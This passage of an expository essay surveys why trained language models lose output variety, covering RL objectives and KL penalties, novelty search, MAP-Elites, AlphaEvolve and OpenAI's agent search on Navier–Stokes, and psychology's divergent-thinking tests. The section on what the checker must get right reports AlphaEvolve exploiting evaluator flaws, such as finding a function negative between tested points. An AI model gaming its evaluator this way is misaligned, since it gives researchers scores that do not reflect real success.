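Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation that fits the overshoot in the 1-or-2 task. They study the path of training instead of its end point. In their simplified setting, a model chooses among a fixed set of outcomes, and training raises the average reward in very small steps with no KL penalty. An outcome's advantage, A, is its reward minus the current average. They show that the balance between two outcomes changes at the rate

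d/dt ln( p(a) / p(b) ) = p(a) A(a) − p(b) A(b)

The model learns from an answer only when it produces that answer, so each answer's advantage is multiplied by its probability. Common answers therefore get more reinforcement than rare ones that are just as good.

Suppose a model writes 3+4 in 45 percent of its tries, 1+2+4 in 5 percent, and a wrong sum in the other half. The average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5. The push on each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.225 for 3+4 but only 0.025 for 1+2+4. If we treat the wrong sums as a single outcome and follow the equation until 1 percent of answers are wrong, the ratio of 3+4 to 1+2+4 grows from 9:1 to about 80:1. After that it grows more slowly, because almost every answer gets close to the average reward and the advantages approach zero.

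Sinha and colleagues go too far when they call collapse inevitable under this objective whatever exploration or regularisation developers add, because a KL penalty can prevent it. The penalty opposes drift in the ratio more strongly as the drift grows, and in the same simplified setting training converges to p*, which keeps the original 9 to 1 ratio. When β is very small, though, the penalty is weak, and developers may well stop training before it has had much effect.

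Their remedy is to divide each reward by the outcome's frequency in the current batch. If twelve of sixteen answers are 3+4 and the other four are 1+2+4, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for each 3+4 and 4 for each 1+2+4. This removes the advantage of being common, and in the simplified setting the probabilities settle in proportion to the original rewards.

Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a set of problems that each have a known list of valid answers, much like Guilford's match puzzles. In one task, the model is shown a pile of blocks from above and has to propose a structure that would look the same from that angle. They trained a four-billion-parameter model in three ways: with GRPO, a common method that compares each answer with the others in its batch; with FlowRL, a method already designed to encourage variety; and with GRPO plus their correction. The table shows the percentage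 of valid answers that each model found.

| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with frequency correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Block structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical expressions | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

The differences are large, and all three methods had the same sampling budget and a KL penalty. The comparison shows that the form of the reward affects variety, but without the untrained model it cannot show how much variety ordinary training had removed.

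The correction preserves only the differences that developers choose to count. In a smaller experiment, 35 paths on a grid led to one goal and 7 led to another, for the same reward. With ordinary training, the agent found both goals early but ended up going to the first nearly every time. With the correction, it kept visiting both but still used only a few of the paths to each. In story writing, no two samples are identical, so every story has the same frequency and the correction has no effect until someone supplies a rule for which stories count as the same.

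### Rewards of one or zero

An automatic check usually gives a reward of 1 or 0, so a model that always writes 3+4 scores as well as one that writes all four solutions equally often. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that without a KL penalty there are infinitely many optimal distributions, and the objective does not favor any of them over the others. Olmo 3's developers left the penalty out, so the formula for p* does not apply to that model. Which optimum such a model approaches depends on the path of training.

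With the penalty, there is a single optimum again. As β shrinks, it approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the base model with its wrong answers removed and the proportions among its correct answers unchanged. If the base model is right 10 percent of the time, a β of 0.23 already makes the optimum right 90 percent of the time, and developers often use smaller values. In the earlier example, filtering would raise 3+4 from 45 to 90 percent and 1+2+4 from 5 to 10 percent, so the rare solution would become easier to find.

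Dymetman argues that models trained on such rewards narrow because the network may be unable to represent the filtered model, while memorising one correct answer is easy. He illustrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if the first and last digits match, which makes nine of the 27 correct. The toy model's only input is the previous digit, so it cannot use the first digit when it writes the third. It can still succeed by repeating the same digit throughout. At a β of 0.2, it put 97 percent of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At 0.1, it put 97 percent on 000 alone. The filtered model would have given about half its probability to the other six correct sequences, such as 010.

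A language model can see all of its earlier tokens, so it does not have this handicap, and Dymetman presents the link to real systems as a qualitative prediction. But he also gave the toy model access to the first digit, which allowed it to represent the filtered model, and training at small β still collapsed. Starting from a solution found under a milder penalty substantially reduced the problem. The usual training can therefore produce a narrow model even when the optimal one is varied.

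This bears on a dispute about the direction of the KL divergence. The standard version, reverse KL, averages over the trained model's own answers. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the narrowing to reverse KL, because a model can keep it low by covering one peak of the target and ignoring the others. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, also treat the choice of divergence as the key to the problem, and Dymetman reports that their alternatives improved both pass@1 and pass@k. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook intuition comes from models too simple for their targets, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A flexible model can match both peaks with either direction. The dispute therefore depends on how closely language models can match their targets in practice, and the match is poor in Dymetman's toy model.

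Switching to a forward KL penalty, which averages over the reference model's answers, does not guarantee variety either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that the optimum under this penalty also concentrates on the strategy with the highest reward once β is small enough. Suppose one strategy starts at 10 percent probability and earns 0.1 more reward than each of the others. Its probability at the optimum reaches 95 percent when β falls to about 0.019 under the standard penalty, or about 0.0056 under the forward penalty. Both thresholds are well above 0.001, the value of β that GX-Chen and colleagues call common.

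### Raters who prefer familiar text

All of these arguments take the rewards as given. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, look at where the rewards come from in preference tuning and argue that people favour text that seems familiar. They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for familiarity, using the base model's own probabilities as the measure of what is familiar:

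R(y) = R_true(y) + α ln p₀(y)

Here α is the strength of the bias. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum turns the bonus into exp( (α/β) ln p₀(y) ), which is the same as p₀(y) raised to the power α/β. The optimum already contains one factor of p₀(y), so the result is proportional to

p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( R_true(y)/β )

If two answers are equally good, only the first factor differs between them, and its exponent is greater than 1 whenever α is positive. When α equals β, the exponent is 2 and a ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1. When α is twice β, the exponent is 3 and the same ratio becomes 729 to 1. For equally good answers, this is like lowering the sampling temperature, except that training has built the change into the model.

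To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. Among 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating, with an estimated α of 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. These estimates cannot be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues averaged the log-probabilities over tokens, while the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

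Equally correct answers can also differ in quality. A clearly written answer may be both more helpful and more predictable, so part of the bias that *Verbalized Sampling* measures could be a reasonable preference for clarity. Even so, the mechanism fits some of the evidence from finished assistants. West and Potts's base model slightly favoured the number 7, and its post-trained versions favoured it strongly. If base models from different companies learn similar tendencies from similar text, sharpening those tendencies would also make their assistants give similar answers, as Jiang and colleagues observed.

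The explanation applies only where people's preferences shape the reward. A program that compares a final number with the correct one does not favor familiar phrasing. GX-Chen and colleagues' bonus is the familiarity term with its sign reversed. Among good answers, it sets α to −β, which makes the power zero and gives those answers equal probability.

### A replacement for Guilford's distinction or a mechanism for it

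The derivations replace one part of the psychological story by explaining how a model can become repetitive without any change in its style of thinking. They also give quantities that developers can adjust, and they show that reinforcement learning does not have to narrow a model. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* constructs a reward that favours whatever the reference model writes too rarely, and the optimum then reproduces a target with two separate peaks. If changing the reward can make the same narrow network varied, "convergent" is a better description of what the training rewarded than of a permanent trait of the network.

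But Guilford used his distinction to classify tasks as well as styles of thinking, and the mathematics fits that use well. The standard objective adds up the rewards of single answers, whereas his divergent tests score the whole set of answers. Sinha and colleagues' correction brings training closer to those tests by making the value of an answer depend on the other answers in the batch. In this sense, the objective gives his distinction a mechanism instead of replacing it.

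The mathematics also explains why a model can repeat itself across separate conversations and still write a varied list, which the label "convergent thinker" cannot explain. The training objective has a separate optimal distribution for each prompt. When a user asks for ten numbers, the whole list is one answer, and the most probable list can be varied. Zhang and colleagues build on this by prompting a model for several answers together with their probabilities.

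The objective cannot explain narrowing that happens before there is any reward. In West and Potts's hide-and-seek game, supervised fine-tuning alone removed more variety than preference tuning did. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that small models trained only to imitate an artificial language were mostly less varied than the language itself. Imitation does not always reduce variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference tuning reduced it. When imitation does reduce variety, the fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference for the reward stage, so the narrowing carries over into p*, but the formula for p* does not explain how it arose.

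The derivations also don't cover prompts that were absent from training. The optimum depends on the reward for each prompt, and nobody rewarded West and Potts's models for hiding in predictable places, yet preference tuning made their hiding places more predictable. Explaining this requires an account of what a network generalises from rewarded answers. The psychological view at least offers the hypothesis that the network has learned a general habit of giving the expected answer.

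## The view that the real division is between proposing and checking

A language model is often only one part of a larger search, and any search needs a source of candidates and a test that keeps some of them. On this view, the useful distinction is between production and evaluation, which Guilford also kept separate, and a model's narrow range of outputs matters only if it leaves the test with too little to choose from. A repetitive model can still contribute to a varied search if other parts of the system keep changing its prompts.

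### Blind variation and selective retention

The psychologist Donald Campbell gave this idea its classic form in 1960. He proposed that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention, which requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the selected ones. He saw natural selection and trial-and-error learning as other cases of the same process. A variation is blind in his sense if the thinker produces it without already knowing whether it will succeed, so it need not be random. Someone who tries the keys on a ring from left to right follows a strict order, but the search is still blind because a key's position on the ring doesn't indicate whether it fits.

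The main objection is that people's ideas are not blind. A mathematician starts with methods that worked on similar problems and ignores most others. Gabora (2013) also objects to the selection half of the theory, using Picasso's sketches for *Guernica* as an example. Each sketch affected the criteria by which he judged the next, so she argues that the sketches never competed in a single generation from which he could select.

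*The Principle of Blind Variation*, which follows a 1974 paper by Campbell, defends him against the charge about blindness. It accepts that people rarely try things at random, but traces the knowledge that guides them to earlier trials whose results they remembered. This makes the theory hard to refute, since any sign of foresight can be attributed to an earlier trial that nobody observed.

Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, gives a more precise reply by treating blindness as a matter of degree. He describes an idea by how likely the person was to think of it, how useful it turned out to be, and how much the person already knew about its usefulness. Someone who applies a familiar formula was likely to think of it and knew it would work, whereas someone who tries an unlikely idea that turns out to be equally useful could not have known that in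 advance. In his account, more creative ideas involve less foresight.

This version suits language models, whose proposals are far from random because they draw on a large record of what people have tried. The search only needs a test that supplies information the proposer lacks, so the proposer need not be blind. Gabora's objection is harder to answer, because it applies wherever people revise their criteria as they go.

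### Three places where a system selects

A system built on a language model can select during training, as it generates each word, and after it has finished several answers. Writers often call all three "selection", although they work differently.

| Place | What competes | What decides | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model's answers to practice prompts | A reward | The model itself, for every later prompt |
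| Decoding | Possible next tokens | The model's probabilities, usually with a random draw | The rest of the current answer |
| After sampling | Finished answers to the user's prompt | A verifier | Which answer the user receives |

Reinforcement learning fits Campbell's scheme, since the model produces a batch of varied answers and the update retains something from the better ones. It retains this as a shift in the model's probabilities, not as stored answers, and the shift also affects prompts that were not in the batch. The closest human comparison is practice, as when a tennis player's successful serves gradually change her swing.

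Decoding chooses each token before there is a complete answer to check. Suppose a model that has to write a sum equal to 7 begins with "3" 55 percent of the time and with "1" 45 percent of the time. After "3" it continues with "+4" in 60 percent of cases, and after "1" it continues with "+6" in 90 percent. Greedy decoding picks "3" and then "+4", which has a total probability of 33 percent, although 1+6 has a probability of 40.5 percent. Greedy decoding can therefore miss the model's most probable answer, and it never checks whether a sum is correct.

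Only selection after sampling resembles a person choosing among ideas. The candidates all exist at once, and the verifier can judge them by a standard that wasn't used to produce them. Selection doesn't change the model, and the rejected answers remain available if the user changes the standard. A model that reasons in writing can do something similar within one answer by trying several approaches and abandoning some, but it judges them with the same token-by-token process that produced them.

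Training can imitate this kind of selection. Suppose a program keeps drawing answers until one passes a check, and returns that one. Let c be the model's total chance of a correct answer. A particular correct answer y can arrive on the first draw, on the second after one failure, and so on, so its probability of being the one returned is

p(y) × (1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + …) = p(y) / c

This gives Dymetman's filtered model without any training. If c is 10 percent, the program needs ten draws on average. An ideally trained model would give correct answers in the same proportions with one draw per answer. Actual training often loses the rarer answers, while drawing and checking preserves the proportions exactly. That is a good reason to leave the model unchanged and work on the check. The drawbacks are that a check must be available whenever someone uses the system, and that the program needs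 a million draws on average if c is one in a million.

### Searches that reward difference

Engineers separated proposing from checking long before language models. In an evolutionary algorithm, a program keeps a population of candidates, copies some with small random changes, scores the copies and builds the next generation from the best. The obvious score, progress towards the goal, fails when the route to the goal first leads away from it, as in a maze where the corridor that ends closest to the exit is a dead end.

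Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley's novelty search, developed from about 2008, drops the goal from the score. It works as follows.

1. Run each candidate and record its behaviour, such as the place where a simulated robot stops in the maze.
2. Measure how far that behaviour is from the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones.
3. Copy and alter the candidates with the largest distances, and add the most unusual behaviours to the archive so that the search gains nothing by returning to them.
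4. Repeat until some candidate reaches the goal.

If b(x) is the behaviour of candidate x and b₁ to bₖ are its k nearest neighbours, the novelty score is

novelty(x) = (1/k) × Σ distance( b(x), bᵢ )

Suppose earlier robots stopped 2, 3, 3 and 4 metres along a corridor, and k is 2. A new robot that stops at 3 metres scores 0, because two others stopped there. One that stops at 9 metres is 5 and 6 metres from its two nearest neighbours, so it scores the average, 5.5, even if it is further from the exit. In Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, robots bred for novelty reached the exit much more reliably than robots bred for closeness to it.

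Researchers call this divergent search, but it can use the same random changes as a search that scores progress, differing only in the score, and each robot still does only one thing. "Divergent" here describes what the algorithm selects for, and the variety comes from evaluation, which popular usage counts as convergent. Sinha and colleagues' correction applies a similar principle to language model training by dividing each reward by how common the outcome is.

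Pure novelty search can fill its archive with strange but useless behaviour. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced MAP-Elites, an algorithm that searches for both quality and variety. The user first chooses the features along which solutions should differ. Mouret (2018) explains in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the algorithm divides the space of possible behaviours into niches and stores the best individual found so far, called the elite, in each one. It then repeatedly picks an elite, makes an altered copy, finds the copy's niche, and keeps the copy only if that niche is empty or the copy is better than the current elite there.

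A search for fast walking robots might have a niche for each number of legs. Suppose the best four-legged robot walks at 1.0 metres per second and the best six-legged one at 0.4. A new six-legged robot that walks at 0.5 takes over its niche, while a new four-legged robot that walks at 0.9 is discarded, although it is nearly twice as fast. An ordinary search would have kept the four-legged robots and lost the six-legged design. Keeping that design can help later if an altered copy of it is faster than anything with four legs, or if the four-legged robots fail on new terrain.

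The variety that MAP-Elites preserves depends on the features the user picked. Mouret argues that elites that behave very differently probably share much of their underlying design and cluster in a small part of the design space. A collection can therefore vary widely in behaviour but little in design, much as the Olmo 3 stories became more varied in wording but more alike in meaning. The method also needs many evaluations, so it suits problems where each one takes little time or compute.

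### A language model as the source of variation

Random changes almost always break a computer program, which limited what older evolutionary methods could do with code. Google DeepMind's FunSearch replaced the random changes with a language model's suggestions. It evolved a single function of up to about 20 lines and found new solutions to the cap set problem, a well-known problem in combinatorics. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files of several hundred lines. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes one round of the process.

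1. The user has supplied a working starting program and an evaluator, a piece of code that runs any candidate and returns one or more scores.
2. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with other earlier programs to serve as inspiration.
3. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt that asks for an improvement.
4. A language model writes a set of changes, and the system applies them to the parent.
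5. The evaluator runs the new program, usually on easy tests first so that it can drop failures early.
6. Promising programs go into the database with their scores, and the next round begins.

In 2025 this process found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous general method, from 1969, needed 49.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts this kind of search with methods that adapt a model's weights to one problem. An AlphaEvolve run does not change the language model's weights. All the progress is stored in the database, so the system selects after sampling and uses the selected samples to shape the next ones.

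Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta (2026), in *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures*, used AlphaEvolve to improve lower bounds on Ramsey numbers. The Ramsey number R(3,13) is the smallest number of guests at a party that guarantees either three people who all know each other or thirteen who are all strangers. A party of 60 guests with neither group proves that the number is at least 61. Nagda and colleagues found one, which raised the lower bound from 60 to 61, and they improved eight other bounds. The largest gain was for R(4,19), from 213 to 219.

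Their evaluator grades programs instead of only accepting or rejecting them. A program that returns an invalid party scores −1, and one that returns a valid party normally earns a point per guest. Matching the record doubles the points, and beating it quadruples them. For R(3,13), where the record is 59 guests, valid parties of 58, 59 and 60 guests score 58, 118 and 240. The program also submits a second, larger party that may break the rules. It earns up to half a point if that party contains fewer forbidden groups than a random one would, so that later rounds can build on a near miss.

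The language model did not propose most of these parties itself. AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for them, and each program tries many parties when it runs. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, they point out that one slow request to a language model can start a search that goes through millions of candidates using little compute. A model with few ideas can therefore start a very large search, as long as one of its ideas is a good way of searching.

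The programs that set new records for Ramsey numbers were somewhat alike. Seven of the nine records came from programs that began with circulant or related cyclic networks, in which the points sit on a ring and the distance between two points around the ring determines whether they are connected. The other two came from programs that began with another family of algebraic networks. The similarity could come from the mathematics, since symmetrical networks often work well for these problems, or from the model's tendencies. Nagda and colleagues classified only the successful programs, so their results cannot show which explanation is right.

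### How much the proposer matters

AlphaEvolve benefits from stronger language models, which suggests that its results depend on the proposals as well as the checking. FunSearch used small models and gained nothing from larger ones, so its results seemed to depend much more on checking than on the choice of model. AlphaEvolve also needs only thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions, but better models are only part of the reason, because it also puts much more information into its prompts.

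Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with a much cheaper one on a problem about functions. The cheaper model needed about twice as many requests to beat the published record but still cost less, at a few dollars in total. On a harder problem about sets of points called Nikodym sets, it could not find the most elaborate constructions. They also noticed that runs with only top models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheaper ones. One explanation they offer is that a weaker model's proposals are worse on average but different from those of a stronger model. They give no figures for this effect, but it counts against the view that only checking matters, because the variety of proposals can change the result even when the evaluator stays the same.

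AlphaEvolve is designed to encourage variety. Its database combines ideas from MAP-Elites with "islands", populations that evolve partly on their own. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) gives program length and code complexity as examples of the features that keep the population diverse. These are easy to measure, but two programs of different lengths can contain the same idea. The system can also vary the wording of its prompts at random. Novikov and colleagues found that scoring programs on several measures often improved results even when only one measure mattered, perhaps because programs that excel in different ways give the model more varied examples. So the number of ideas still matters when production is separated from evaluation, but it should be judged for the whole system, which can be varied even if the model alone is not.

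Knowledge also improves the proposals. Georgiev and colleagues first asked AlphaEvolve, without a hint, for small Nikodym sets in a grid of q² points, and it saved only about q log q points. They then told it that a saving of about q^1.5 was possible, which is much larger when q is large. It immediately began to find savings of that order and eventually matched the known result. The hint changed what the model proposed, while the evaluator's scoring stayed the same. As Campbell's critics would expect, variation worked much better when it was better informed.

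### What the checker has to get right

A search finds whatever its evaluator rewards, including candidates that score well only because of a mistake in the evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues saw AlphaEvolve exploit such mistakes. If a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator tests it only at certain points, the search can find one that is negative between those points. A strict score can also give too little guidance. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than counting the touching pairs because it reflected small improvements.

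People design these scores, and the effort varies widely. Georgiev and colleagues needed a few hours on average to set up a problem. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes experts who spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that would lead it to valid solutions. They learned what to ask for partly by seeing what the system produced. AlphaEvolve's evaluator stays fixed within a run, and candidates do compete on equal terms there. But Gabora's objection applies to the project as a whole, which is more like Picasso's sketches because the results of one run changed the criteria for the next.

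Recent work also separates proposing from checking. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in May that AlphaEvolve had suggested quantum circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier, conventionally optimised designs. In September, *Large solution-free sets via combinatorial degenerations* (2026) used AlphaEvolve for computer searches, while the mathematicians supplied the ideas and proofs and verified the examples it found.

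A good score on many examples is still not a proof. Georgiev and colleagues had AlphaEvolve look for constructions of Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, that would work for infinitely many prime numbers, but the evaluator could test only some primes. They asked Deep Think, a reasoning system, for a general proof, and in one case used a third system, AlphaProof, to turn the argument into a form that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proof was too hard for AlphaProof, so they checked it by hand. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, also combine AI proposals with formal checks, using teams of agents to improve quantum algorithms for chemistry and fusion research. (An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, with tools such as a way to run code.)

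### Ten thousand agents and one proof

The largest published example of such a search is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that it can, showing that a fluid that starts at rest can reach unlimited speed in a finite time under a smooth outside force. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that a computer had checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics.

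OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company divided agents into groups that could communicate internally, with some groups trying to prove that flows stay smooth and others trying to prove the opposite. A team of nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used its coding tool Codex to collect their most useful insights, and passed these between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and produced the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started.

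The work on Navier–Stokes alone took about 130 billion output tokens. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reported that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars".

The Lean check was decisive for trusting the result, but it did not guide the search the way AlphaEvolve's evaluator does. After the agents found the proof, another model, GPT-6 Astra, needed a further 17 hours to formalise and verify it. During the search, agents and researchers had no complete proof to test, so they had to judge which partial ideas were promising. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, Dan Roberts, one of the researchers, compared the researchers' role to a bumblebee "cross-pollinating across different groups". The search therefore depended on informal judgments along the way and a strict check at the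 end. OpenAI has described the check in much more detail than the judgments.

Some of the direction also came from outside the system. OpenAI began after hearing rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved. The rumours concerned work by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and the credit is in dispute. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, suggests that knowing an unpublished solution exists may be enough to start an expensive search for it. If so, a rumour can give direction to a whole research programme, as the hint about Nikodym sets did for AlphaEvolve.

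Nobody outside OpenAI knows how varied the 10,000 agents' attempts were, because the company has not published how many distinct approaches they tried, how often different groups arrived at the same idea, or how many complete but faulty proofs they produced. Agents running on the same model may not explore different approaches even when instructed to. The number of agents doesn't show how varied their attempts were either, because the pass@k formula assumes independent attempts and these agents shared a model, exchanged messages and received each other's insights. They could have explored thousands of routes, or a handful in great depth. Finding out how much variety contributed would require repeating the search with the same amount of computing but having every group follow one approach.

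## The view that the human distinction does not carry over to machines

Researchers often measure how varied a model's answers are by giving it tests from psychology and comparing its scores with people's. Critics of this practice argue that the scores mean something different when a machine takes the test. The tests depend on the test-taker writing one list, remembering the earlier answers, finding each further answer harder, and not having read anyone else's answers. These conditions roughly hold for a person taking the test, but much less so for a language model. Some critics add that Guilford's distinction between divergent and convergent thinking was never well established even for people.

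### Doubts within psychology

Guilford's evidence came from factor analysis, in which many different sets of factors can reproduce the same test correlations equally well. The analyst has to choose among them, and Guilford chose the set closest to what his theory predicted. In 1973 the psychologists John Horn and John Knapp applied the same procedure to theories they had generated at random, and found about as much support for those as for Guilford's. His results therefore give little reason to believe in 120 separate abilities.

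A stricter test partly supported *Structure of intellect*. *Guilford's Facet Theory of Intelligence* (1981) re-analysed seven of Guilford's data sets with a technique that measures how well a statistical model fits the data. Models with uncorrelated abilities did not fit, but when the abilities were allowed to correlate, Guilford's scheme fitted better than the alternative. The results therefore support his categories more than his belief that the abilities are independent. This matters for anyone who cites him to predict that developers can raise a language model's divergent production without affecting anything else.

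Research on intelligence also suggests overlapping abilities. Kim's 2005 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) found an average correlation of .17 between intelligence and divergent-thinking scores. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (2021) pooled 849 correlations from 112 studies, with 34,610 people, and found an average of .25. Much of the increase probably came from correcting for unreliable measurement. At .25, the two sets of scores share about 6 percent of their variation. The correlation rose to between .31 and .37 when people took the tests under exam-like conditions, were told to be creative, and were scored on originality.

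Most intelligence test questions have a single correct answer, so these figures are indirect evidence of how convergent and divergent production relate in people. The two tend to rise together, though weakly. Human psychology therefore does not support the view that a model loses variety because it gains accuracy.

Schools and employers would most like the tests to predict who will do creative work. Kim (2011) reports a correlation of .33 between creative achievement and scores on the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, a widely used set of tests scored for fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration. Other divergent-thinking tests had weaker correlations with achievement, and intelligence tests had a correlation of only about .16. A correlation of .33 leaves almost nine-tenths of the variation in achievement unexplained.

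It is also hard to say what the tests ought to predict. Treffinger, Renzulli and Feldhusen (1971), in *Problems in the Assessment of Creative Thinking*, called this the criterion problem. Teachers and classmates who were asked to name the creative pupils usually named the ones with the highest marks or IQs. Judging people by their inventions or works of art looked more promising, but the judgments were unreliable.

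Originality scores are also flawed because they partly measure quantity. A common method counts an answer as original if nobody else in the sample gives it. Suppose every answer has a 2 percent chance of being unique. Someone who writes 5 answers has a 10 percent chance of producing at least one unique answer, and someone who writes 50 has a 64 percent chance, even though their answers are equally original. Researchers can ask judges to rate the ideas instead, but studies differ in whether judges rate novelty, cleverness or overall creativity.

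Arthur Cropley raised a different objection in a 2006 article in praise of convergent thinking. He argued that divergent thinking alone may produce ideas that are merely unusual, and that creative work also requires knowledge of the field and the ability to recognise which new ideas are effective. Cropley counted that recognition as convergent thinking, so he was largely defending what Guilford called evaluation.

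Defenders of the tests accept much of this but claim only that the scores measure creative potential, not creativity itself. Treffinger and colleagues had already suggested that divergent thinking might be necessary but not sufficient for creative problem solving. On that reading, a correlation of .33 is respectable, because achievement also depends on training, persistence and luck.

This is a fair reply for people, because researchers have compared people's scores with their achievements, but that evidence does not transfer to models. To speak of a model's creative potential, researchers would have to show that models with higher scores also do better creative work.

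### One list or many

A person who takes the brick test writes one list, whereas a model can write as many as the researcher requests. Within-list variety is the difference between the items in one answer, and between-sample variety is the difference between separate answers to the same prompt. A model can show a great deal of either kind without any of the other.

Suppose there are 100 uses for a brick, ten in each of ten classes, such as building, weighing things down and grinding. One model always lists the same ten uses, one from each class. Under Guilford's scoring it gets 10 for fluency and 9 for flexibility, the maximum for ten answers. Another model picks a class at random and lists all ten uses in it. It also gets 10 for fluency but 0 for flexibility, so it looks like a much poorer divergent thinker.

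The ranking reverses when each model answers many times in separate conversations. The model with the fixed list never gets beyond its original ten uses. With the random-class model, any given use has a 90 percent chance of being absent from any one list, so the average number of different uses after n lists is

100 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Number of lists | Different uses from the fixed-list model | Different uses from the random-class model, on average |
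|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 41 |
| 16 | 10 | 81 |
| 50 | 10 | 99 |

A single list from the fixed-list model scores high, but drawing more lists adds no new uses. The model is still the better choice for someone who wants a few ideas and will read only one list. For a program that draws sixteen lists and tests every use, the random-class model is better, even though its flexibility score is zero.

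Guilford's definition of divergent production covers both variety within a list and variety across lists. He had no reason to specify which he meant, because each of his test-takers wrote only one list. Researchers who apply the definition to a model need to specify which they mean, because calling a model a poor divergent thinker is otherwise ambiguous in a way that saying the same of a person is not.

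The two kinds of variety differ because of memory. Psychologists have long observed that people tend to give more original answers later on, probably because they have used up the obvious ideas. A model can benefit in the same way within one long list, but not across sixteen separate conversations, where it cannot see its earlier answers.

The closest human equivalent to sampling one model sixteen times would be to ask someone for uses of a brick, erase their memory of the answer, and ask again, sixteen times in all. Nobody can run that experiment, but if they could, people might repeat themselves a good deal. Asking sixteen different people is not equivalent, because they have led different lives. If one model's sixteen answers are more alike than sixteen people's, that is useful for choosing between a model and a crowd, but it does not show that the model is less varied than a single person.

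Originality also depends on the comparison group. Suppose the fixed list includes grinding the brick into pigment, a use that one person in a hundred suggests. This answer is rare among people's answers, but the model gives it in every conversation. Treffinger and colleagues mention that in the 1960s a researcher named Starkweather tried comparing each child's response with that child's other responses instead of with other children's. In research on children this was a variation in method, but with a model the choice of comparison group can determine whether an answer counts as original at all.

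### High scores, similar answers

Models now do well on tests of a single response. Huang, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners*, reviewed research up to June 2026 and found that models beat the average person on divergent-thinking tasks in most independent comparisons, by about 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.5 standard deviations puts the average model response above about 69 percent of people's. Huang and colleagues add that the advantage depends partly on how many ideas the models produce, and that the best people still score higher.

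*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison. It tested AI systems such as GPT-4 against 100,000 people, and the systems outscored the average person but not the most creative people, according to TUN's *Study Finds AI Can Beat Average Human Creativity, but Not the Best*. The second finding is less informative than it sounds, because the top scorers in a group of 100,000 are there partly through luck. A fair test would compare them with the top scorers among as many model responses, although the extra attempts would hardly help a model that gives nearly the same response each time.

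Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, measured individual scores and variety across a group in the same experiment. They gave three tests to 22 models and 102 people. In the Alternate Uses test, participants listed uses for a book, a fork, a table, a hammer and a pair of pants. In Forward Flow, they started from a word such as "candle" and gave a chain of up to 20 words, each the next to come to mind. In the Divergent Association Task, they tried to list ten words as unrelated in meaning as possible.

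Models from one company might resemble each other just because they share a developer, so Wenger and Kenett's main comparison used only seven models, each from a different company. They scored each response's originality by how far its meaning was from the prompt or, in the word tests, by how far apart its words were in meaning. They then embedded each respondent's whole answer and measured the distance between respondents.

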